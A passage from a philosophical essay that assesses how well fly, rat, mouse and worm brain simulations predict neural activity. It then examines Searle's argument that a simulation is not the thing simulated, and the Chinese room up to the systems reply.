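The results for the fly are better. Its brain has between 130,000 and 140,000 neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 of them and more than 50 million synapses, using a wiring diagram of an adult fly. Each simulated neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, like the model neuron in the first section, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and a threshold of −45. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells, which the researchers inferred from each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter. The electrical values come from earlier work on flies.

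The only number left to set was the strength of a single synapse. They chose 0.275 millivolts so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis for feeding, to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. A synapse's effect fades faster than the membrane can respond, so by the model's equations one spike at one synapse raises the next cell's voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time.

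The modellers tuned a single number in the simulation to match one fact about the circuit's behaviour. But adjusting one number can't make a simulation fit much else, and the results depended mostly on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when they used the real strengths.

They then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and used light to activate the same types in living flies:

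| | Living flies lifted the proboscis | Living flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 types | 1 type |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. However, only 14 types had any effect in living flies, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, as 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent without the 106 above.

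In the model, taste neurons known as Ir94e inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong response to sugar. This prediction was surprising because earlier research had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Experiments confirmed both the inhibition and its limit. Activating the neurons made living flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but did not stop them from responding to a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons did stop the response to the strong solution.

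The model also worked for grooming, although grooming data weren't used to set its synapse strength. Two groups of vibration- and touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses strongly activated aBN1, though you would expect both to activate it from the synapse counts alone. Three inhibitory neurons apparently counteract the other group. Calcium imaging in living flies found the same difference between the groups, but nobody had yet tested the explanation.

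The predictions are coarse, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. Every simulated neuron is also silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron at rest has no effect. In living flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so frees the cells that neuron was suppressing. In the model that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. The model also did not predict the importance of a type called Usnea. When the team interfered with Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if those neurons had been silenced, which suggests that the fly's wiring diagram leaves out the same kind of signal as the worm's.

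Most of the simulated brain was also inactive during these tests. Sugar activated 45 neurons at the weakest setting and 455 at the strongest, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. A feeding reflex therefore seems unlikely to reveal any laws that apply only to whole brains.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe another fly model from 2024, which covers about 45,000 neurons of the visual system. Its builders adjusted the strengths of synapses until the network could detect movement in film clips. They did not tune it to recordings of neurons or specify which cells should respond to which direction of motion, but it reproduced the direction preferences that physiologists had found in real cells. This shows that a model tuned only to what the whole network does can still predict how individual cells respond.

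### The rat's cortex

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland attempted a much more detailed simulation of a small piece of mammalian brain. In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues published the project's model of part of a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* gives the model's size as 31,346 neurons of 55 different shapes.

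No wiring diagram of this tissue existed, so the team generated one. They placed model neurons in a virtual block of cortex, found the points where a branch of one cell came close enough to another to form a synapse, and discarded candidate synapses until the totals matched counts from real tissue. Writing for the project in *A data-driven pipeline for digital reconstruction of somatosensory thalamic microcircuitry*, O'Reilly, Iavarone and colleagues (2017) said it had shown how to reconstruct dense circuit maps from sparse data and predict new findings.

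Its successor has about 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe its anatomy in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe its physiology in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*. The modellers fitted the ion channels of each type of neuron to recordings from single cells, and the synapses to recordings from connected pairs. A reductionist could fairly call the fitted descriptions laws of the parts.

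Even a large simulated block of cortex is cut off from the rest of the brain, which supplies most of its synapses. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* uses a piece of the model with 211,712 neurons and describes how the modellers replaced this missing input with random noise injected into every cell. An algorithm chose the amount of noise so that the network as a whole would fire at low rates, as in a living animal, and respond realistically when something touched a whisker.

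*Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* reports that simulated responses to a whisker flick closely match data from living animals, and says this implies high precision. But the match is much weaker evidence than it seems if the modellers set the noise partly to produce realistic whisker responses. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that whisker signals mainly go to a different part of the somatosensory cortex from the one in the model. The team recreated five laboratory experiments, two of which they used for calibration, so the other three are better evidence.

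Critics objected to the method as well as the results. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac complained that the procedure produces wiring that is realistic only statistically, one of many connectomes a rat might have had. Eve Marder's work on parameter degeneracy shows that different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce very similar activity, so a model that matches the activity may still have the wrong properties.

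Degeneracy is a serious problem for understanding how the rat's cortex works, but a less serious one for the argument against causal holism. If many arrangements of ordinary neurons would produce the observed activity, then ordinary neurons are enough. This does not show that nothing else contributes to the activity in the rat, especially since the modellers adjusted the noise to get the result.

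### The mouse's cortex

The Allen Institute for Brain Science had more recordings from the region it was modelling. Its 2020 model of the mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones so that the detailed ones don't sit at an artificial edge. The modellers adjusted the connections in each layer until the neurons' firing matched recordings from living mice. They also predicted features of the wiring, and independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

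In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model failed to reproduce the pattern of currents flowing into and out of cells at different depths, which its builders had not tuned it to match. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Rimehaug's team improved the model by adding feedback connections and adjusting the strengths of other connections. A reductionist would recommend adding what real brains have and the model lacked, but because the team also retuned the model, we can't attribute all of the improvement to the new connections.

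A model can also predict neural activity without describing the brain's parts. In 2025 Wang and colleagues published an artificial neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how neurons would respond to new films without using a wiring diagram. Its success is not evidence against causal holism, because the network learned from recordings of intact brains.

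The whole-cortex simulation that a Japanese and American team presented in November 2025 has the opposite strengths. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) reports 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and GEN's *Brain simulation* reports 86 connected regions. According to ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier*, the team ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku, using the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. A film in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the simulated cortex at rest, with voltages changing in many separate compartments of each neuron.

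Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate, and that a realistic one would need much more experimental data. He described the result as a demonstration of technical feasibility. It is good evidence that computers can handle this many parts, but we cannot judge a simulation's accuracy from its size.

### How much detail is enough?

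Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. They think it is still unresolved which dimensions matter. A faithful simulation might need to include hormones, gap junctions, particular proteins or glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and they think only experiments can settle the question.

Neuropeptides are the most likely to be necessary, at least in worms. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included any. Randi and colleagues suggest that this kind of signalling may work especially well in an animal as small as the worm, because the molecules don't have far to drift. Mammals have neuropeptides too, but in a larger brain the signals may be slower or weaker, or may not reach as far.

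The fly model leaves out neuropeptides and still gets most of its predictions right. This is compatible with the worm results because the two teams tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all in a well-studied reflex, while Randi and colleagues tested how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which have no strong connection. A model can probably predict a reflex carried by a chain of strong synapses even if it is wrong about many weaker influences.

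There is less evidence about glia. Zanichelli and colleagues cite experiments in which neurons and astrocytes, a type of glial cell, showed coordinated activity while mice recalled a fear memory. This makes it plausible that astrocytes contribute to memory, but a simulation could leave them out if their activity only follows that of the neurons. To find out, researchers would need to interfere with the astrocytes alone and see whether a neurons-only model then makes wrong predictions.

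Whether a simulation needs to include the chemistry inside cells depends partly on how much time it covers. Each run of the fly model covers one second, and it is reasonable to treat synapse strengths as fixed for that long. A simulation of a fly learning to avoid an odour would need rules for changing its synapses, and those changes depend on molecules inside the cells. Modellers might still be able to summarise this chemistry in a simple rule, without simulating every molecule.

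Adding detail does not always improve a model, because the added detail requires more values to be measured or estimated. The rat model has far more realistic neurons than the fly model, but its wiring is an educated guess and its background input is noise. The fly model combines crude neurons with measured wiring, and it has made riskier predictions that turned out to be correct. The brains and the tests were too different for a strict comparison, but these results give some support to measuring the connections before making the model neurons more realistic.

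### Is anything left over?

Several of these simulations still make large errors, but the errors would be evidence of a missing law only if modellers had described the parts well, and nobody has. The worm simulation that Randi and colleagues tested had no neuropeptides and used general assumptions about cells' electrical behaviour. Its wiring was also only approximately right for the worms in the experiment, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another. A reductionist would also expect a simulation with these gaps to perform badly.

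When researchers have found the source of an error in a simulation, it has been a missing part or a missing interaction between parts. RID's unexplained influence in the worm apparently came from neuropeptides, and the Allen Institute's model needed feedback connections. The neuropeptide results refute one reductionist claim, that the wiring diagram alone determines what a nervous system does. But they don't support causal holism, because a molecule that leaves one cell and binds to a receptor on another is an ordinary interaction between parts. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of worm peptides and receptors, and a modeller could add them to a simulation without referring to the brain as a whole.

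The simulation also did poorly on the mutants, and no one has fully explained why. Of the results in this record, this one comes closest to the remainder that holism predicts. But it is only weak evidence for a special law, because the researchers knew no more about the mutants' cells than about those of normal worms, and the mutation may not remove every signal that travels outside the synapses.

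The successes are only modest evidence against holism, for a similar reason. The fly model is the best example of a simulation built mainly from measured parts, and its success counts against the idea that even simple reflexes require laws of the whole. But it barely weakens the view that such laws appear only in memory, thought or large-scale brain activity.

A worm could provide a fairer test, because it is small enough for researchers to measure nearly everything. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating its neurons to find out how each one turns inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. They would still have to separate each neuron's own rule from the effects of the network around it. Randi and colleagues considered doing this by inferring the direct connections between cells from the measured responses in their atlas, but thought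 their data might be too noisy.

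## Searle's claim that a simulation is not the thing simulated

Suppose the worm project succeeded, and a simulation built from each neuron's own rule matched a living worm on every measurable variable. Searle's first objection would still apply, because the simulation would be an excellent model of a worm rather than an actual worm.

Searle made this objection near the end of his 1980 paper. He had already used the Chinese room to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and he wanted to explain why so many people thought it was. He thought their view should have seemed suspicious from the start, because computers can simulate many things besides minds. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He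 called this mistake confusing simulation with duplication, and considered it the same whether the subject was pain, love, thinking, fires or rainstorms.

In 1980, Searle used the storm comparison as part of a diagnosis and relied on the Chinese room for his argument. He later relied more on the storm. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* (2026), quotes a passage from Searle's book *Consciousness and Language* in which a model of consciousness is related to consciousness just as a model of rainstorms in London is related to the rain. People now often use the comparison as a complete argument against conscious computers.

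Searle accepted that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, because anyone who duplicates the causes exactly can duplicate the effects. He also allowed that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He considered this a question for scientists, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. But he denied that a program could be enough by itself for thinking, just as a simulation of lactation could not give us milk.

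### Better forecasts, no more water

Suppose 20 millimetres of rain fall on a town. A coarse weather model, which divides the region into squares ten kilometres across, predicted 12 millimetres, and a finer model with better measurements predicted 19.6. The error fell from 8 millimetres to 0.4, but the room containing the computer stayed dry both times. The programmers could add a variable for the amount of water in every coat in town and calculate that accurately too, but running the model still wouldn't make any coat wet.

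The number 20 in a computer's memory can exactly match the reading on a rain gauge and have nothing else in common with rain. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) gives the example of the equation x² + y² = r², which describes the shape of a circle completely but isn't round.

If experience is like wetness, a brain simulation would not have it, however accurate the simulation became. The argument from simulation needs a reason to think that experience is different from wetness in this respect.

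### Sums that survive simulation

The main reply to Searle is that simulating some things produces the real thing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a desktop calculator. A program that simulates one by imitating its logic gates, the small circuits that combine 1s and 0s, still does real arithmetic.

If you type 2 + 2 into the simulated calculator, it adds 10 + 10, because 2 is 10 in binary. The right-hand column gives 0. In the next column, the two 1s give 0 and carry 1, so the result is 100, which is binary for 4. In a physical calculator, the carried 1 is a voltage at the output of a gate, whereas in the simulation it is a number that the program stores as the state of that gate. The answer is 4 either way, so the simulated calculator really adds, and you could use it to do your accounts.

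Searle could accept this. He agreed that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities" but denied that it understood anything. On his view, neither calculator knows that "4" means four, so the simulation has everything the original had. Some critics of computational functionalism go further and say that a machine adds only relative to people who interpret its symbols, but that would be true of both calculators. The example therefore refutes the general claim that a simulation is never the real thing, but leaves open whether minds are also an exception.

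Chandaria and colleagues also note that digital currency is real currency, whereas a simulated tikka masala is not real food.

### Which properties survive

We can state the difference between storms and sums precisely. Let s and t be physical systems in particular states. For something that takes time, such as adding, they can be short stretches of a system's history. Let g be the rule that takes each of them to the more abstract state that the simulation keeps, so that g(s) might be a list of wind speeds and rainfall totals. Then a property P survives simulation only if:

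P(s) = P(t) whenever g(s) = g(t)

The abstract state g(s) must determine whether the system has the property. If two systems share an abstract state but only one has the property, the property depends on something the simulation leaves out.

A street during the storm and a computer running a perfect simulation of it have the same abstract state, including 20 millimetres of rain, but the street is wet and the computer is dry. This one pair is enough to show that simulation doesn't preserve wetness.

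Anything that shares the abstract state of a calculator adding 2 and 2 is also adding 2 and 2, and this includes an accurate simulation of the calculator. Adding, in the sense in which calculators add, consists in getting from the right inputs to the right output, and the abstract state includes those. The simulation may not preserve the calculator's other properties. The simulated calculator has no battery and doesn't fit in a pocket, so it is better to ask which properties a simulation preserves, rather than which things.

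The third example is laser light. The pseudonymous blogger Wyrd Smythe points out in *Real vs Simulated* (2019) that physicists simulate lasers very precisely, yet no simulation, however accurate, can produce photons. A computer does give off infrared photons because it is warm, and its screen gives off visible ones, but it doesn't produce the narrow, orderly beam that the simulation describes. This is true even if the computer and a laser share the same abstract state, with the same numbers for excited atoms and for photons between the mirrors.

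| Property | A pair with the same abstract state | Do they differ? | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetness | A street in the rain and a weather computer | Yes | No |
| Laser light | A laser and a computer simulating it | Yes | No |
| Addition | A calculator and a simulated calculator | No | Yes |
| Experience | A brain and a computer simulating it | Unknown | Unknown |

Lasers are a better comparison for Searle than storms, because engineers have built them from different materials, including ruby, gases and semiconductors. Searle's Martians would be like a second kind of laser. But even if minds could exist in several materials, that doesn't show that they could exist in software. Chandaria and colleagues warn against a similar inference, from the fact that different materials can play the same role to the conclusion that any material can.

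By the same criterion, when a property survives simulation, the simulation has to be accurate about whatever determines it. A simulated calculator gives wrong answers if the program gets one logic gate wrong, but modelling the calculator's temperature more accurately makes no difference to its sums. If experience is like addition, a brain simulation needs to be accurate down to some level, and we would want to know which. But we can't discover that experience is like addition by making the simulation more accurate, since a weather model can also become more accurate without producing any rain.

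We can't find out by studying brains alone, either. Among real storms, g(s) does determine wetness, because the street is wet whenever the rainfall total is 20 millimetres. The rule fails only when we include computers in the comparison. Similarly, neuroscientists might discover that everyone whose neurons fire in a certain pattern is in pain. This would be an important law about people, but it would leave open whether a computer with the same pattern in its memory is in pain.

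Reichert's example of a pendulum and a weight on a spring shows another consequence. For small swings, the same equation describes both. A pendulum 2.45 metres long and a one-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre each take about 3.14 seconds to go back and forth. A single run of a program can therefore simulate either of them, and nothing in the computer determines which. Whatever carries over from the system to the simulation must be something the pendulum and the spring have in common, such as the pattern of their motion. A computational functionalist should accept this, since the claim was that brains and computers might have a computation in common.

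### Chalmers's version of the criterion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) had already given a similar test in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 but published much later. He calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. A property is an organizational invariant if every change that keeps this pattern also keeps the property. Such changes include stretching the system, moving it, and replacing small parts with others that do the same job.

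Most properties of a system can be lost even when its parts keep interacting in the same way. If you move an aeroplane to the ground, it is no longer flying, even if its parts still interact as before. If you gradually replace a stomach's parts with metal ones that affect one another in the same pattern, it eventually stops digesting food. Chalmers adds that a tube of toothpaste stops being one if you replace the toothpaste with peanut butter.

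David Chalmers answers Searle that a running simulation is a physical process as well as a description. If it has the same causal topology as the brain, it will reproduce the brain's organizational invariants, the properties that depend only on that topology, and merely simulate everything else. He thinks that most mental properties are organizational invariants, and he argues separately that experience is one too, using a thought experiment in which neurons are replaced one at a time.

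He also separates two kinds of mental property. Learning, for example, is a matter of how a system's states affect one another and its behaviour, so it plausibly survives simulation. How an experience feels is a harder case, because the feeling doesn't seem to consist in performing a function. Searle rejected this division, saying that love and pain were neither harder nor easier for a computer than thinking. But the criterion applies to each property separately, so a simulated brain could turn out to learn without feeling pain.

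### The level that experience depends on

Chandaria and colleagues use the criterion to test the storm argument. They start from three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system does, the algorithm it uses, and the physical things that carry out the algorithm. For example, a system that puts a list of names in order could use any of several sorting methods, and either a laptop or a person with index cards could carry out any of them.

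Each level leaves out some of the detail in the one below it. Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level for consciousness as the least detailed one that still includes everything consciousness depends on. This is the algorithm for a computational functionalist, the input and output alone for a behaviourist, and the physical level for someone who thinks consciousness requires particular biochemistry.

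A simulation keeps the algorithm but not the original material. If the critical level, the level of detail that matters for having a mind, is the algorithm or anything more abstract, then a simulated mind is a real mind. If it is more detailed, the simulation leaves out what matters. Chandaria and colleagues use a hurricane instead of Searle's fire and rainstorm, and conclude that the argument "simply assumes an answer" about the critical level, though they don't claim to have shown that minds are like calculators.

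I think this is right about the storm comparison taken alone. It is less fair to Searle's 1980 paper, where the Chinese room comes first and is supposed to show that the algorithm isn't enough.

Reichert reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing two readings of the storm argument. The first is that a simulation of consciousness isn't consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulation" means a fake, but functionalists never claimed that fake consciousness was real. The second is that a simulation of a brain isn't a brain, and so isn't conscious. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow unless only brains can be conscious. Reichert adds that assuming a simulated brain *would* be conscious also begs the question.

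Chandaria and colleagues divide the physical level into three views, which emphasise different things: the physical cause-and-effect structure inside the system, its functions as a living organism, and its connection with its surroundings. Proponents of all three might reject a program on an ordinary computer but disagree about what to build instead. Someone who cares about cause and effect inside the machine might accept special hardware that someone who cares about life would reject. Chandaria and colleagues also admit that a single critical level is an idealisation, because consciousness might depend on conditions at several levels. A simulation would then preserve some of what is needed and lose the rest.

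### Who has to prove what?

A defender of Searle could say that almost everything we simulate is like the storm. Simulated planets, stomachs, furnaces and aeroplanes all lack the most important properties of real ones, and Chalmers agrees that most properties fail his test. So if someone claims that minds are among the few exceptions, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence.

Harnad develops this argument by contrasting a synthetic heart, which pumps blood, with a simulated heart, which pumps nothing even if every step in the program corresponds to something in a real heart. A simulated furnace can't heat a real house either. In his terms, the program mirrors the causes formally without having them. Nobody mistakes a simulated planet for a real one, because anyone can see that nothing in the computer is moving through space. But only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so no such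 observation can correct someone who mistakes a simulated mind for a real one.

Harnad suggests that feeling, like heat, may depend on some physical process beyond the computation, which could be artificial rather than neural. He also thinks that even behaving like a person requires a robot with real sensors and moving parts, because sensing and moving, like flying, are not computation.

This explains how people could be wrong about simulated minds without noticing. But the same fact makes it just as hard to notice if Harnad is wrong. We know that the simulated furnace is cold because we can put a thermometer on the computer, but we have no instrument that shows the absence of feeling. In the comments on *Real vs Simulated*, a reader called SelfAwarePatterns said it is easy to name what simulated water and lasers lack, and asked what a simulated brain lacks. Smythe answered that it lacks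 phenomenal experience. But that was the very point in dispute, and nobody can check for the absence of experience as they could for the absence of water or photons.

Counting examples doesn't help much either, because the exceptions, such as addition, sorting and keeping accounts, are all ways of handling information, and thinking looks more like these than like rain. Searle replied that if "information processing" implies understanding, as it does when a person does arithmetic, then computers don't do it. But if it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, he argued, then stomachs and thermostats do it too, and we learn nothing special about minds from the comparison.

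The second half of this argument is too hasty. A computational functionalist needs to claim only that some complicated kinds of information processing produce a mind. A thermostat's trivial information processing is no more a problem for this view than a thermostat's metal is for the view that engines are made of metal. Still, Searle is right that calling something "information processing" doesn't prove anything.

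Someone who claims that a particular simulated brain feels pain needs to give a reason, and so far the analogy with calculators shows only that the claim is not absurd. But Searle also has to support his own, very general claim that no program could ever be enough to produce a mind. A long list of other things that programs can't produce, such as storms, may justify starting out sceptical, but it doesn't make his claim certain.

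### Simulated rain and simulated people

Another common reply is that simulated rain does make simulated people wet. Harnad accepts a version of this when he says that a simulated furnace heats a simulated house.

The reply partly succeeds. When Searle points out that a simulated storm leaves us dry, he is looking for its effects outside the computer. But a mind doesn't need such effects to be real, just as my headache can be real without giving you one. If a simulated brain had experiences, they would belong to the simulated person, and we shouldn't expect to see any sign of them in the computer room. Our staying dry is therefore weak evidence about whether the simulation has experiences or what they are like.

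But it doesn't follow that anyone in the simulation feels wet. The program might represent a man with 300 grams of water in his coat, and then represent him as shivering and going indoors. Searle could accept this and say that the man's discomfort is just as simulated as his coat. Whether the man feels anything depends on whether running the program is enough for feeling, which is the original question. Reichert makes the same point in a footnote, saying that the answer probably depends on whether you accept computational functionalism.

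He also considers whether we might be living in a simulation. If we are, then simulated people can be conscious, because we are conscious. But anyone who thinks simulated people can't be conscious would take our consciousness as a reason to reject the idea that we are simulated.

### Does the computer resemble a brain?

So far I have mostly assumed that a computer that simulates a brain shares the brain's organisation and differs only in material. Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, gives reasons to doubt this. He was responding to Nick Bostrom, who argued that if future civilisations run enough detailed simulations of people like us, we are probably simulated too. Beisbart grants for the sake of argument that any matter with the right structure would be conscious, but questions whether a computer that simulates a brain has that structure.

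He distinguishes four ways in which a simulation can represent something. A brain simulation contains equations about the brain, which make it a mathematical model. These equations describe an imaginary system of idealised neurons, which is a fictional model. The computer may also show pictures or films of the results, such as the Allen Institute's film of the mouse cortex, which are pictorial models. The computer itself may be a material model, like a small car used in a wind tunnel to model a full-sized one.

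The first three give us no reason to think the computer is conscious, so whether it is depends on the hardware. Solving equations about brains doesn't make a machine resemble a brain, the imaginary neurons don't exist, and films leave out far too much.

Beisbart shows that the hardware does resemble the brain in one respect. The model neuron starts at −70 millivolts and reaches −67.5 after one millisecond. One state of the computer causes it to print −70, and a later state causes it to print −67.5. We can therefore match the computer's states with the model's states, and match these with groups of real brain states that fit the same numbers. If the simulation is accurate, the corresponding brain states follow one another in the same order as the computer's states.

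But this resemblance is limited to the states of the whole system and their order. The parts don't affect each other in similar ways. In a real neuron, charge leaks through a membrane and the voltage changes. In the computer, a processor fetches a number, subtracts it from −45, multiplies the result by 0.1, adds this to the old number and stores the answer. The stored instructions that make the processor multiply help cause the new value, and nothing in the neuron corresponds to them. The computer may also keep the same variable in different places at different times, so the machine may have no lasting physical part that stands for the neuron.

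Anyone who thinks that a computer is conscious because it simulates a brain faces a dilemma. The computer states that correspond to conscious brain states have no simple physical property in common. Beisbart compares this collection of states with "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. We don't expect laws of nature to mention grue things, and we shouldn't expect consciousness to depend on a collection like this either. The alternative is that only the computer's natural physical properties matter. But in those terms, a computer simulating a brain does much the same as one simulating a galaxy, so if the brain simulator is conscious, the galaxy simulator should be too.

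Chalmers could answer part of this. He allows us to replace the links between parts, such as mechanical links with electrical ones in a telephone exchange, as long as the pattern of dependence stays the same. In a simulated brain, changing the stored voltage of one neuron would change what happens to the neurons it connects to, just as in a real brain, so perhaps the processor is only an unusual kind of link. Beisbart would reply that we can find this pattern only by dividing the computer into unnatural parts, and that if we use natural ones, the two systems don't have the same organisation. They then disagree about how natural the parts have to be, and I don't know of a principled way to settle that.

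Beisbart states most of the limits of his argument himself. He sets aside computers whose electronic components are connected like neurons, although such a machine might closely resemble a brain. He also sets aside the possibility that a computer is conscious because of the computations it performs, whatever it simulates. A computational functionalist can therefore accept most of what he says about hardware. Someone who expected the simulation to be conscious because it works like a brain inside would find this harder to accept.

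Searle's distinction shows another limit on what accuracy can prove. The same brain simulation could run on an ordinary supercomputer or on a machine with one circuit for each neuron, and print the same numbers. Both would be equally accurate, but only the second would have parts that interact like a brain's. If consciousness depends on how the parts interact physically, one machine might be conscious and the other not, and we couldn't find out which by comparing their outputs with a real brain's.

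### The premise that Searle still needs

Searle's argument from storms to minds needs the further premise that, for any program, something could run it without having a mind. Under the criterion, he must find two systems with the same abstract state, only one of which understands or feels anything. We can find such a pair for rain by seeing that the street is wet and the computer is dry. Looking can't settle whether a system understands, so Searle offers the man in the Chinese room, who supposedly understands no Chinese despite running the same program as a system that does.

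## The Chinese room, and whether a whole can have what no part has

Searle invented the Chinese room to argue against the claims that a computer running a certain kind of program literally understands stories and that the program explains how people understand them. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs of this kind in the 1970s. They answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories left out. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it. A program like Schank's could give the same answer because it held general information about what happens in restaurants.

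His method was to imagine what it would be like if his own mind worked in the way the theory describes.

### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese symbols, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means.

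The people outside have names for these things that he doesn't know. They call the first batch a script, Schank's term for background information about a situation such as a meal in a restaurant. The second batch is a story, the third is a set of questions, the symbols he hands back are his answers, and the English rules are the program.

They also give him stories in English and questions about them in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Eventually the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's either. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, whereas all he knows about the Chinese one is which shapes to hand back after which other shapes. Searle concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand the Chinese story either, because it has nothing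 that he lacks.

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. He thought a computer's understanding, like his understanding of Chinese, was zero rather than partial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
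2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few critics deny that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Most of the disagreement is about whether he is the one who should be expected to understand it.

### The argument without the room

Ten years later, in *Scientific American*, Searle stated a more general argument, with three premises that he called axioms:

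1. Computer programs are formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is sufficient for it.

Searle concluded that programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them. A program is formal because it consists of rules for handling symbols, and those rules never refer to what the symbols stand for. A thought has content because it is about something. If you think about the last presidential election, certain words may go through your mind, but your thought is about the election because of what those words mean to you. Searle called form "syntax" and content "semantics".

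Searle thought the first two axioms needed little defence, and he used the Chinese room to support the third. But he also said the third axiom was true by definition at one level, and later in the article he called it a logical truth. To show this, he imagined getting bored in the room and deciding to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking through the window might take them for stock market predictions. Searle thought nothing about how the symbols were shuffled made any of these interpretations the right one. He later argued that even the syntax depends on an observer's interpretation.

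A critic could reply that good interpretations are harder to find than this suggests. A reader can easily interpret three symbols as the opening of a chess game, but after a thousand symbols, almost any such scheme would have produced illegal moves unless the reader kept changing it. Even if Chinese were the only interpretation that made sense of the whole conversation, this wouldn't show that the symbols meant anything to the man or to the room.

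The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who replied to Searle in the same issue, thought he was mistaking ignorance for a logical truth. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The theory is correct, but visible light oscillates at least 400 trillion times a second and nobody can wave a magnet that fast. They suggested that manipulating symbols in a small, slow room might similarly produce no understanding that we would notice. Searle answered that physics explains how moving magnets cause electromagnetic waves, whereas symbols considered only as symbols can't cause anything except the next step of the program.

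Other critics accept that symbols in a sealed room mean nothing, but think the symbols would gain meaning if the computer were connected to the world by putting it inside a robot with cameras and arms. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle imagines himself in a room inside the robot's skull. The robot picks up a hamburger, which causes the Chinese symbol for a hamburger to arrive in the room, but he has no idea why it came. He also pointed out in 1980 that anyone who wants to add the robot has already admitted that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols. This is a good point against strong AI as he defined it. But he again judges whether the robot understands by what the man inside knows.

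### The man as a part

The systems reply was the first objection Searle discussed in 1980. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, scratch paper, pencils and stores of symbols. They think the whole system understands Chinese. Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit. The Churchlands made the same kind of point about people: "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does."

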